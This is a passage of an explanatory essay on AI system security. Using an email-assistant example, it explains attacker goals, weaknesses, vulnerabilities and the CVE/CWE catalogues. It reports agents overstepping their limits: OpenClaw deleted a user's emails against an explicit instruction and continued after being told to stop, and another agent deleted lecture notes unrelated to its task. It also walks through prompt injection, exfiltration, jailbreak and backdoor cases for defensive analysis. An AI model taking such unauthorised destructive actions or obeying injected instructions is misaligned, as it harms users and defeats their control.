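# Attackers' goals and exploitable weaknesses in AI system security

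## The basic terms and one example

Computer security is the study of how computer systems can be harmed and what their owners can do about it. AI system security is the branch that deals with systems containing AI models. Much of its recent work concerns agents. An agent connects a language model (a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given) to other software, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as sending a message or running a program.

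When an AI system causes harm, an investigator needs to find out whether somebody intended it, what that person wanted, and what in the system allowed it to happen. The attacker's goal is what the person wanted. A weakness is whatever in the system allowed the harm, and an ordinary mistake can trigger it without an attacker. People often confuse the two. Shirey (2007) complained in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949) that writers misuse the word "threat" to mean a vulnerability.

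### A mail assistant and its parts

One example is an assistant that manages a person's email. It reads incoming messages, searches the user's files when a reply needs them, keeps notes from one session to the next, and can send and delete messages. Similar products are in everyday use. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, Egbon (2026) wrote that giving Anthropic's model Claude access to an inbox could be helpful, but warned readers not to let it send mail without their approval.

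An assistant like this is an agent system, with more components than its user sees. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways into such systems, sets out a reference design that fits the mail assistant. The model is at the centre. The tools around it are ordinary programs, one each for sending mail, deleting mail and opening files. A retriever searches the user's documents. It converts the query into a list of numbers, finds stored passages whose numbers are close to those, and adds the passages to the text the model reads. A memory holds the current conversation and notes from earlier sessions. Some designs add a planner, which splits a request into steps. The system repeatedly plans a step, chooses a tool, runs it and records the result until it has met the request, used up its budget or refused.

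The model only produces text that amounts to "delete these messages", and a tool then deletes them from the mailbox. The designer can therefore choose whether to put a check between the model and the tool.

That point is a trust boundary, a place where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha advises treating the model there as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything runs. The inbox is another boundary, because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. The file store has a less obvious one, since some of the user's documents arrived as attachments from other people. There is also a boundary between sessions, because if the assistant makes a note about a stranger's message on Monday, the note's contents look like the assistant's own on Tuesday. Outgoing mail is the boundary where private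 material can leave.

It is hard to say how much to trust the model itself. Shirey sorts components into three classes. A "trusted" component enforces the security policy on the others, and the system's security depends on its working flawlessly. A "benign" component enforces nothing but holds sensitive permissions; its owners rely on it not to break the rules on purpose and expect its accidents to be small. An "untrusted" component is assumed to be deliberately malicious. The mail assistant's model holds the permissions of a benign component, but its accidents can empty a mailbox and a stranger can steer it by sending an email. Dehghantanha puts the model's weights (the numbers set by training) in the trusted base, meaning the parts whose compromise undermines everything else, but treats their output as untrusted. Anyone who tampers with the weights controls the assistant, but even intact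 weights can produce unsafe output.

### The standard terms

The first term is security policy, because nothing counts as a security failure without one. Shirey defines it as rules that direct how a system protects its sensitive and critical resources. In plain terms, the rules set out what must not happen. The user of a mail assistant has almost certainly never written a security policy, but would readily agree to rules such as "strangers don't read my files", "nothing goes out in my name that I wouldn't send" and "mail I want to keep stays where it is".

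Assets are the things the policy protects. For the assistant, these are the mail, the files, the notes, and the passwords and access keys that let it into the user's accounts. Dehghantanha adds a less tangible asset, the integrity of the agent's own behaviour. The agent should keep serving the user's aims and not somebody else's.

Security specialists traditionally sort harm to an asset under three properties. *Confidentiality* means that data reaches only those with permission to know it, so the assistant breaks it by forwarding a contract to the wrong person. *Availability* means that authorised users can use the asset on demand, so an assistant breaks it by jamming the mail account. *Integrity* means, in Shirey's wording, that data has not changed or vanished "in an unauthorized or accidental manner". Shirey also records a definition from an international standard that mentions only unauthorised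 change, and under that definition a purely accidental deletion may not count as an integrity failure.

A weakness is a property of a system's design, code or configuration, or of a model's trained behaviour, that can contribute to harm under some conditions. It is a vulnerability in a particular system if someone or something can reach it and use or trigger it in a way that violates the security policy. Shirey's definition of a vulnerability covers only exploitation. One of several definitions in the online glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is broader and includes a weakness that could be "accidentally triggered or intentionally exploited".

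A threat source is whatever triggers or exploits a vulnerability, and its official definition is also wider than a newcomer might expect. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines it as either an intent and a method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, or a situation and a method that may exploit one by accident. The *threat source* entry in the same NIST online glossary has slightly better wording, because it says "accidentally trigger" instead of "exploit" for the second case. "Exploit" suggests a purpose, and a user who clicks the wrong button by mistake has none. Both definitions count that user as a threat source, just as they count a burglar.

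The guide lists four types of source: hostile attacks, human errors, failures of equipment the organisation controls, and disasters outside its control. Its example is a server that goes offline, which could have any of five sources: an outsider flooding it with traffic, a malicious administrator taking it down, an honest administrator making a mistake, a part failing, or a power cut. Shirey uses "attack" only for intentional acts and "threat action" as a wider term that also covers accidents.

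A technique is the method an attacker uses to pursue a goal. An effect is what happens to the system or to people, whether or not anyone intended it. Shirey's nearest equivalent to an effect is the "threat consequence", which has four basic types: unauthorised disclosure, deception, disruption, and usurpation, where someone gains control without the right to it. The definitions of these four types don't depend on intent either.

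### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack that places instructions in text a model reads, so that the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the whole sequence, with no separate way of handling instructions and data. The attack looks similar to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ended up running as a database command.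 Programmers fixed that problem by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database could never mistake one for the other. Language models have no equivalent way to receive the two separately. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark off outside text, or scan for suspicious messages. These measures may make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate the weakness completely.

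David C uses the name for both the attack and the vulnerability behind it, as catalogues of threats do. It is clearer to keep the name for the attack and call the missing separation between instructions and data a weakness. David C prefers the comparison with a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. For example, a stranger who cannot delete the user's mail can write to the assistant, which can delete it.

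### Two ways to lose a year of mail

Suppose that the assistant's delete tool removes any number of messages at once, permanently, and asks nobody to confirm.

One morning, an unknown sender emails a user a polite question about prices. The email also contains an order to delete last year's mail, written in white letters on a white background, which the user will never notice but the model reads like any other text. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model reads them all and produces both the summary and a request to the delete tool. The tool runs the request and deletes four thousand messages.

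The same loss can happen without the stranger. The same user, wanting a tidier inbox, types "Clear out last year's mail", meaning that the old messages should be archived. The model instead outputs the same deletion request to the same tool, which deletes the same four thousand messages.

Somebody who examined only the mailbox afterwards could not tell which of these had happened. The differences lie further back.

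| | The stranger's message | The ambiguous order |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | An attacker | A careless user |
| Goal behind the loss | To destroy the mail | None: the user wanted to keep it |
| Technique | Prompt injection | None |
| Weakness at the start | The model does not keep instructions apart from data | The model acts on one reading of an unclear order without asking |
| Weakness at the end | Permanent bulk deletion with no confirmation | The same |
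| Effect | Loss of a year's mail | The same |

Repairing the weaknesses one at a time shows where each one matters. If the delete tool kept everything in a bin for thirty days, the user could get the mail back in either case. Marking off outside text more firmly might have stopped the stranger, but it wouldn't have helped with the user's unclear order. If the model had reliably asked "archive or delete?" when a user's order was vague, it would have protected the careless user but not stopped the stranger, who could have written a clear order.

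A goal is what a person wants, while a weakness is something a system can let happen. The weakness exists even when no one has the goal, and a badly worded request could still trigger it. The stranger would still want the mail gone after the weakness was repaired, and might look for another way.

Practitioners have found that they need this separation. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own products to find their faults. The team analyses its findings under separate headings for the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. In the paper's worked example, which is close to the stranger's message, a scammer mails hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises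 mail, and the assistant presents the user with a malicious link. The harm depends on the link, which might lead to stolen data or to malware on the user's computer. The technique and the weakness are the same in either case, so an investigator can't tell from them alone what the scammer was after.

Two real incidents resemble the example of the ambiguous order, and the reports of them mention no attacker. In February 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. By Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog, the order was clear. The agent was to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the system replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to save space, and the instruction was lost. OECD's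 *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the event as a malfunction in which the agent ignored a safety rule. Yue's explanation accounts better for how the deletions began than for why they continued, since a screenshot shows the agent carrying on despite several messages telling it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a later case in which the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes, though its task had nothing to do with deletion.

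Losing mail through the ambiguous order is a security matter under Shirey's definition of integrity, which covers accidental loss. Treating it as one also fits NIST's list of threat sources, which explicitly includes human error. The case is weaker if integrity means only freedom from unauthorised change, because the user had every right to delete the mail and gave an order that could reasonably be read that way. Even then, closing the case as "user error" leaves the delete tool unchanged, and the next person to trigger it may be a stranger.

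## What an attacker's goal is

The stranger who used the assistant to delete a year of mail wanted the mail gone, perhaps because a rival firm had paid for the deletion or because of a grudge. In ordinary speech, "goal" can mean either the deletion or the payment, and writers on security also use it for the intermediate steps.

### Motive, goal, intermediate aim and effect

Theft shows the differences between motive, goal, intermediate aim and effect more clearly than deletion does. Suppose a thief wants a contract from the user's files because a competitor will pay for it. The motive is money, and the goal is a copy of the contract. The thief cannot open the files but the assistant can, so the intermediate aim is to make the assistant use its tools for the thief. The effect is whatever then happens. If the plan works, the assistant mails out the whole folder that contains the contract.

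Any one of these can change while the other three stay the same. A former colleague with a grudge could want the same contract, use the same tools and receive the same folder. Another thief, also after money, might want the customer list, which is in the same folder. An investigator who only saw the folder leave could not tell which document the thief wanted. The thief could also have a different intermediate aim, such as getting the user's password to copy the folder directly. The effect would change if the user noticed the outgoing message and cancelled it, because nothing would leave even though the thief wanted and tried the same thing.

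OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for sharing information about attackers, has separate fields for motivation (why the attacker wants something) and goals (what the attacker is trying to do). In one example, an attacker motivated by personal gain aims to steal credit card numbers and runs campaigns with more detailed objectives, such as breaking into a large retailer's payment systems. The standard's fictional gang "Evil Org" is motivated mainly by gain for the organisation, and its goals are to steal bank money and credit cards. "Disco Team", the gang in OASIS's *Identifying a Threat Actor Profile*, also steals card details, but for personal gain.

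Earlier work had already separated an attacker's goal from the attack's effect. Howard and Longstaff, in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), define an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes "to achieve an unauthorized result". The steps must be intentional, but the action doesn't have to succeed in changing its target. By that definition, the thief attacked the assistant even if the user cancelled the message. A year earlier, Howard had classified 4,299 internet incidents using separate categories for attackers, results and objectives. Applegate and Stavrou consider this classification notable because it went beyond the technical details.

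### The goals in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, published in March 2025. They classify attacks along five dimensions:

1. the type of system, which is either predictive (it assigns labels or estimates values) or generative (it produces text, images or other content)
2. the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place
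3. the attacker's goals
4. the attacker's capabilities and access
5. the attacker's knowledge of the system

The theft of the contract is an attack on a generative system at the deployment stage, after training has finished. The thief's goal is a privacy compromise. The thief's capability is "resource control", the ability to alter material that the model will read while it runs, here by sending an email. The thief probably knows very little about the model, which makes this a black-box attack. Someone who knew everything about the model, including its weights, could mount a white-box attack.

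Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's goal by the property of the system the attacker wants to violate, not by motive. A thief after a contract and a jealous spouse after private letters therefore have the same goal. Three goals apply to both predictive and generative AI, and a fourth applies only to generative AI.

*Availability breakdown* means stopping other people from using the system reliably and without delay. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that tell a model to do a long task before it answers, or not to use its search tool. A user who asked the mail assistant for a summary would be left waiting.

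An *integrity violation* makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants instead. In a well-known example from predictive AI, an attacker alters a stop sign so that an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Researchers have also used hidden instructions to make generative AI produce false summaries and suppress particular sources. Hijacking an agent so that it carries out the attacker's task is also an integrity violation.

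*Privacy compromise* means gaining access to restricted information, which may be the training data, the model's weights or the documents the model can consult. In one example, which closely resembles the contract theft, hidden instructions cause a model in an email program to forward certain messages to an inbox the attacker controls. Security practitioners would traditionally call this a breach of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to.

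*Misuse enablement* applies only to generative AI. The attacker wants to get around the owner's technical restrictions on how the system is used, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written for this purpose. The attacker is a user of the system, and the people the output harms may never have used it themselves.

Deleting the user's mail is an integrity violation, because the stranger made the agent do the stranger's task. The user can no longer get at the messages, but Vassilev and colleagues define availability as access to the AI system's own outputs and functions, and the assistant still works. Shirey's definition would also make the deletion an integrity failure, but of the mail rather than of the AI system.

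#### Techniques and goals

The technique alone doesn't identify an attacker's goal, because one technique can serve different goals. Vassilev and colleagues explain that they list some attacks several times in their taxonomy's index for this reason. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from a third party rather than the user, appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Prompt injection in general appears under all four goals.

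In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the page where the index begins in the report by Vassilev and colleagues. The point still holds, because the chapter on indirect injection covers the same three goals and speaks of "at least three". Some techniques do narrow the possibilities. Membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, appears only under privacy, so an investigator who found signs of it would learn something about the goal. A hidden instruction in an email reveals very little about the goal until the investigator reads it.

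The index also lists supply chain attacks at the same level as the four goals. The term describes where the attacker got in, which is through something the developer obtained from elsewhere, such as a model or a plug-in. Suppose the maker of the mail assistant built it on a third party's model that somebody had trained to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appeared. The phrase might make the assistant leak files or give false summaries, and either would be a supply chain attack. The chapter on attackers' goals doesn't include supply chain attacks, so the index is broader than the definition it appears to follow.

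#### What the taxonomy leaves out

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures without an attack, and give inaccuracy as an example. They place such flaws outside their report's scope and leave attacks on the computers and platforms that host AI to traditional security taxonomies.

This limit is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks, but it matters to anyone who uses one as a list of what can go wrong. A delete tool that doesn't ask for confirmation is in scope when a stranger triggers it, but not when the user triggers it by typing "Clear out last year's mail".

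### Seven goals for attacks on agents

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK* gives a longer list of goals for attacks on AI agents, labeled G1 to G7. It divides them into enablers, which give an attacker more leverage, and outcomes, which do the damage.

| Goal | What it could mean for the mail assistant | Group |
|---|---|---|
| G1: data exfiltration | The contract reaches the thief | Outcome |
| G2: integrity subversion or safety bypass | A summary leaves out a warning from the bank | Either |
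| G3: privilege escalation | A stranger gets the use of the file and mail tools | Enabler |
| G4: resource abuse | The assistant repeats paid searches until the bill is enormous | Outcome |
| G5: fraud | The user's contacts receive a false invoice | Outcome |
| G6: persistence | A stranger's instruction stays in the notes for later sessions | Enabler |
| G7: supply chain compromise | An update installs a send tool that somebody has tampered with | Enabler |

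G2 belongs to both groups because an attacker may want the bad output for its own sake or as a way to something else. The list has no separate goal for destroying data, so the goal of the stranger who wanted the mail gone fits best under G2, which includes actions that break the system's policy. In NIST's taxonomy, the same attack similarly falls under integrity.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the path from G3 to G1 to illustrate how an enabler leads to an outcome. In the mail assistant, the path would start with a thief who can get text to the model but can't access the files. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, an instruction in the thief's message leads the model to request the contract. The file tool confirms that the assistant has permission and opens the file.

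The thief has now achieved G3, because the thief's words caused an action that the thief had no right to perform. The thief has not yet achieved G1, because the contract has only moved from the file store into the text the model is working on. The model then produces a second request, to mail the contract to an outside address, and the thief achieves G1 when the mail tool sends it.

Requiring the user to approve every outgoing message could stop the theft between those two requests. The thief would then have read a file inside the system without authorisation but disclosed nothing to anyone outside, though the thief's goal would be unchanged. A different attacker in the same position could have sent the false invoice and so reached G5, so a defender who detects the privilege escalation still doesn't know what it was for.

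### Whether an enabler is a goal

If a goal is a state of affairs that an attacker wants to bring about, then control of the assistant's tools is a goal, even if the attacker wants it only as a means to something else. The thief wants control only to get the contract, and wants the contract only to get the money. A rule that excluded everything wanted for a further purpose would exclude most of the outcomes too. Counting access as a goal also has long-standing precedent, since Howard and Longstaff's definitions include "increased access" alongside disclosure of information, corruption of information and denial of service.

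On the other hand, calling both G3 and G1 goals makes one theft look like two. It can also hide what is at stake, because an incident report that gives the attacker's goal as "privilege escalation" leaves out the contract. Vassilev and colleagues run into the same difficulty with model extraction, in which an attacker works out details of a model by sending it queries. They list it under privacy compromise but say it is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", since knowing the weights makes stronger attacks possible. Misuse enablement is similar, because someone who gets round a model's refusals normally wants the answer it refused to give.

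One test is whether the attacker would still want the enabler after getting the outcome another way. If a colleague of the user handed over the contract, the thief would no longer need the assistant's tools, so gaining them was an intermediate aim. Someone who planned to sell control of the assistant would still want it, so for that person control was the goal. A fixed list therefore can't settle whether G3 is a goal, because the answer depends on the attacker.

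G7 is a weaker candidate than G3 or G6. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish it from persistence because the attacker tampers with the materials used to build and deploy the agent. They also include "supply chain" in a separate list of entry points. A saboteur might want to corrupt a supplier's products for its own sake, but most attackers would want to for what it lets them do later. For them it is a route, as it is in NIST's index.

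### The limits of goal analysis

An investigator can see from the assistant's logs which files it opened, but has to infer what the attacker wanted. OASIS's STIX standard allows for this by defining a threat actor as someone "believed to be operating with malicious intent" and making the field for goals optional. The inference is fairly safe if the log contains a contract addressed to a competitor. It is much weaker if the attack stopped after the assistant opened the file, because a thief, a blackmailer and a person testing the system could all have left the same record. Under Howard and Longstaff's definition, even calling the event an attack requires an inference, because the steps have to be intentional.

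Intel's *Threat Agent Motivations* (2015) suggests that inferring an attacker's motive is still worthwhile because it helps defenders concentrate on the most likely targets. Criminals with a strong profit motive generally take only what they can easily turn into cash, while people who want notoriety ignore targets that would bring them no attention. A spy with an ideological motive may work quietly for years. These are generalisations, however, and defenders can seldom tell from a single malicious email which type of attacker sent it.

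Attackers' goals can also change. A thief looking for the contract may find the payroll and decide it is worth more. An instruction that someone planted in the assistant's notes as a prank could be used for a theft a month later. A goal recorded at the start of an investigation can therefore be correct for the first message but no longer correct by the third.

Some people only want to find out whether a trick works. A student might send the assistant a hidden instruction to delete old mail without caring about the mail or knowing whose it is. The loss would be the same as if a rival had paid for the attack. Standard forms handle such cases awkwardly. The list of motives in STIX, which OASIS adapted from Intel's account and *Attack Motivation* reproduces, begins with "accidental". A person who causes harm by accident has no motive for it, so this entry uses the motive field to record that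 there was none.

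## What a weakness is, and when it counts as a vulnerability

The deletion depended on properties that the mail assistant had before the stranger's message arrived, whatever the stranger wanted from it. Security specialists record such properties in two public lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a number to individual flaws in particular products. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs CWE and acts as secretariat for CVE.

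### Types of flaw and flaws in products

CWE grew out of CVE. As MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* explains, researchers had shared names for individual vulnerabilities but no consistent way to describe the mistakes behind them. Some described the method of attack and others described the damage. Neither told a programmer what had made the attack possible. A forerunner of CWE sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. The current edition, *CWE List Version 5.0*, has 956 weaknesses. MITRE keeps methods of attack in a separate catalogue, CAPEC.

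Cisco, which makes network equipment, describes a weakness as "a condition in software, firmware, hardware, or a service component" that could contribute to vulnerabilities in certain circumstances. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also define it as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The second definition is broader because it doesn't mention exploitation. It would cover the assistant's delete tool even if only an ordinary user, and never an attacker, triggered it.

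A record for GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss their work, shows how the two lists are connected. According to the copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record names the product and the affected versions, from 16.0 up to three repaired releases. It also gives the type of weakness, CWE-1427, which other products could share.

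Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability can depend on how it came about. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities (the organisations that issue CVE numbers, many of them software suppliers) to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not when an authorised user has made a well-documented change to the defaults. If the mail assistant comes with permanent bulk deletion and no confirmation step, that should count as a vulnerability. If the user has switched off a confirmation step that was on by default, the assistant deletes mail in the same way, but the product has no vulnerability in this sense.

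The stranger's attack used two weaknesses, which would probably get separate records under the CVE rules. Numbering authorities should consider whether someone could fix each flaw independently, and the assistant's maker could fix either of these without changing the other. Interdependent conditions should get a single record, for example when one programming error can occur only after another.

A missing CVE number is poor evidence that a product is safe, because some real vulnerabilities never get one. Numbering authorities should not issue a number for a product that was never publicly available, so an assistant that a company built for its own staff could have GitLab's flaw and not appear on any list. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number the flaws their models find in other people's software. Under the programme's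 *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, such companies also should not issue a number if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to security in practice.

### Prompt injection as a test case

The catalogue's entry for prompt injection, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts for a large language model (LLM) from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate name, calling it an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses".

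A report of a prompt injection describes what the attacker did but not which weakness made it possible. CVE records often conflate the two. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which collects the records under CWE-1427, includes a November 2026 record stating that REMS, a product of the company OpsTree, "contains a prompt injection vulnerability". Logged-in users could make the product's chat assistant disclose its hidden instructions. The record describes the technique and the effect in words but gives the weakness only as a CWE number, which the reader has to look up.

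MITRE warns that CWE-1427 applies to a prompt injection only if the fault lies in how the product generated the prompt. The root cause may be a different weakness if the main concern is jailbreaking or sensitive information that somebody inadvertently put in the prompt. The same is true if the product built its prompt from third-party sources it should not have trusted, which can happen in indirect prompt injection.

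In a jailbreak, a user gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. This can happen even if the chatbot perfectly separates the user's words from the developer's, because the user is allowed to ask for things. The fault is more likely to be in how the maker trained the model to refuse.

Indirect injection is harder to classify. In its longer description of CWE-1427, MITRE mentions data from sources such as Wikipedia and advises developers to consider any source of untrusted data potentially malicious. This suggests that indirect injection belongs under CWE-1427, although the warning is a reason to think it may not. The mail assistant has to read strangers' mail, so that mail is a legitimate source. The problem is that a stranger's text can work as an instruction, which CWE-1427 describes well. The case would be different if the developer had the assistant download its standing instructions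 from a web page that anyone could edit. The developer would then have given strangers the authority to instruct the assistant, and keeping instructions apart from data would not help.

"Neutralization" here means making input harmless to the component that receives it. In MITRE's example, a program takes the IDs of two CWE entries and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem about a parrot after the second ID, and the chatbot adds verse to its explanation. The programmer can fix this by rejecting any input that isn't "CWE", a hyphen and some digits, because valid input has a fixed form. Email has no fixed form, so a similar filter could not tell an instruction to delete last year's mail from an ordinary sentence about last year's mail.

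MITRE rates cleaning up user input as highly effective, and building prompts that separate the user's input from the developer's as moderately effective. The first rating looks too high for free text, since MITRE also writes that the model often has no way to distinguish malicious text from the rest of a prompt.

Another of MITRE's examples is an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its instructions. A user asks it to repeat what it knows about the secret, and it does. MITRE first suggests adding instructions never to reveal the token, then suggests a design that keeps the secret out of the instructions. The second remedy is much better. It also shows that the underlying mistake was to put the secret where the model could repeat it, so this example comes close to a case for which MITRE recommends considering another entry.

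MITRE describes the consequences of CWE-1427 as "entirely contextual". A chatbot might produce a racial slur, but if the same model's output goes to a program that runs code, an attacker might be able to run commands on the machine. The same weakness can have different effects depending on what the developer connected to the model.

### Why AI attacks and weaknesses are hard to tell apart

MITRE first included prompt injection in the catalogue as an example under command injection (CWE-77), an older weakness in which outside input changes a command that one component sends to another. In November 2024, it gave prompt injection a separate entry, CWE-1427, as a more specific type of command injection. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, added the category *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (CWE-1446). In a note to that category, MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI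 are still hard to tell apart from the weaknesses that make them possible.

Part of MITRE's explanation is that much of the latest research has studied attacks or described how developers design and build AI systems, and the few projects that focus on weaknesses are at an early stage. Many public reports of AI vulnerabilities also involve ordinary weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software.

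AI researchers and MITRE also disagree about how different AI is from other software. The researchers attach great importance to the fact that models mix control (what to do) with data (what to do it to). MITRE considers AI less different, because CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from a design, a line of code, a setting or training data.

This rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it may make the confusion worse. A reviewer can often find a flaw in conventional code by reading it, whereas a tester usually finds a flaw in a model's behaviour by attacking the model, so the description of the flaw tends to be a description of the attack. For example, "the model is susceptible to jailbreaks" means only that a certain kind of attack works. A more useful description would identify a property that a developer could address, such as "the model refuses a request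 in English but answers it in Welsh".

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a view that gathers the relevant entries, shows how much of AI security is ordinary software security. Of its 17 weaknesses, 13 are general ones, such as failing to check whether someone has permission to perform an action. The other four are specific to AI:

- A system that recognises images or sounds does not properly handle inputs that cause it to detect the wrong thing (CWE-1039).
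- A product does not sufficiently check what a generative model produces (CWE-1426).
- A product builds prompts in a way that lets outside data pass for the developer's instructions (CWE-1427).
- A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many erroneous or unexpected outputs (CWE-1434).

The categories overlap even here, because MITRE also lists the last three weaknesses under its heading for general weaknesses, which it describes as frequent in products that don't use AI. Yet one of the three, failing to check a generative model's output, seems possible only in a product that uses generative AI.

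MITRE released version 5.0 of the catalogue on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), most of the important changes concern how it stores information. MITRE renamed "categories" to "groupings" because people confused them with classes, which are broad types of weakness. An entry can now specify which dimensions of a weakness it focuses on, such as behaviour or technology, and editors can mark two entries as overlapping. These changes could eventually make it easier to explain how an AI weakness differs from related ones.

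The new edition has not changed the treatment of prompt injection much. In CIRCL's copy, CWE-1427 has the same definition and the same warning about other root causes. The entry now uses the catalogue's new labels for stages of AI development, and one of them marks training as a stage at which the weakness can arise. The definition still attributes the problem to how the product constructs its prompts. Both can be true, but they place responsibility on different parties, since the company that trains a model is often not the one that builds a product with it.

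### How a vulnerability depends on a policy

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described a program that detects people in images but makes mistakes when there are winter hats in them. The example comes from the institute's comments on NISTIR 8269, an earlier NIST draft about attacks on machine learning.

Suppose a company uses the program to guard a building at night, and its policy is that nobody gets in unseen. The weakness is a vulnerability there because a person in a woolly hat can walk past the camera undetected. A burglar could exploit it on purpose, and a cleaner could trigger it by accident. Now suppose a shop uses the same program to count its customers. In January, when more of them wear woolly hats, the count is too low and the manager brings in too few staff, but this doesn't violate any security policy. If the shop later connects the program to its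 burglar alarm, the weakness will become a vulnerability even though the software hasn't changed.

The CVE Program applies similar reasoning to products. Getting past a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product fails to detect a specific pattern that its maker explicitly says it detects. The person detector might therefore deserve a CVE record if its maker had advertised that it recognised people in winter clothing. Physical attacks should count only if the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against them. For example, if a device has a feature that erases its data after several failed logins, a way to get round the erasure is a vulnerability.

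Policies also change over time. The CVE Program allows for new vulnerabilities that result from changes in attitudes, such as attitudes toward protocols that send data without encryption. A product that was acceptable at release can later count as vulnerable because people expect more of it.

The drawback is that a supplier could avoid having vulnerabilities by promising nothing. The word "implicit" in the CVE definition partly prevents this. The maker of a mail assistant is still expected to stop strangers from deleting the user's mail, even if no document says so. The procedure also helps. The supplier usually gets the first chance to issue a CVE number, but if the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the programme decides. Other numbering authorities should accept a supplier's judgement that a vulnerability exists, but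 the rules for determining vulnerabilities include no equivalent provision for its judgement that none exists.

Some weaknesses in CWE, like vulnerabilities, depend on a policy as well as on facts about the system. MITRE defines CWE-1426 as a failure to make sure that a model's output fits "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". A chatbot that prints a customer's home address has this weakness if its maker meant to keep addresses private, but a public directory that prints the same address does not.

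### Whether a capability can be a weakness

Following instructions well makes a language model more useful, but it is also why the stranger's message to the assistant worked. If a weakness is any property that can contribute to harm under some conditions, then following instructions is a weakness, but so are being able to send mail and having an electricity supply. This definition is too broad to help a developer decide what to repair.

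The names of CWE entries suggest a narrower reading, because many contain words such as "improper", "missing" and "unnecessary", which compare the product with what it ought to be. One of the general weaknesses in MITRE's AI view is "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" (CWE-250), also called "Excessive Agency", which means performing an operation with more authority than it needs. By this standard, the assistant's ability to delete a message is not a weakness, because the user wants it. But the ability to permanently delete four thousand messages without asking probably is, because tidying an inbox doesn't require it.

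OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, also includes "excessive agency" in its list of risks for language model applications. Constantin reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…* (2026) that OWASP moved it from sixth place to third in that year's list. The weakness is the excess authority, which a developer can reduce by removing a tool, limiting how many messages the tool can delete or requiring approval.

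Following instructions is a harder case because a developer can't simply remove the excess. The assistant uses the same ability to obey the user as it does to obey a stranger. Improving that ability could make the assistant more secure if it got better at following the developer's instruction to ignore orders in incoming mail, or less secure if it got better at following everyone's instructions. So the weakness seems to be the failure to distinguish whose instructions count, while the ability determines how much damage that failure can do.

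Upgrading a model can create a vulnerability where there was none. Suppose a developer leaves a password in an old file in an obscure format, knowing that the assistant's model can't read it. A year later the developer switches to a better model that can. The assistant now has access to the password, although nobody has touched the file. The CVE Program recognises something similar in cryptography, where faster computers have made once-acceptable algorithms insecure. Relying on the model's inability to read the file is most naturally described as a weakness from the start, which the new model turned into a vulnerability.

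### Whether a model can have a CVE record

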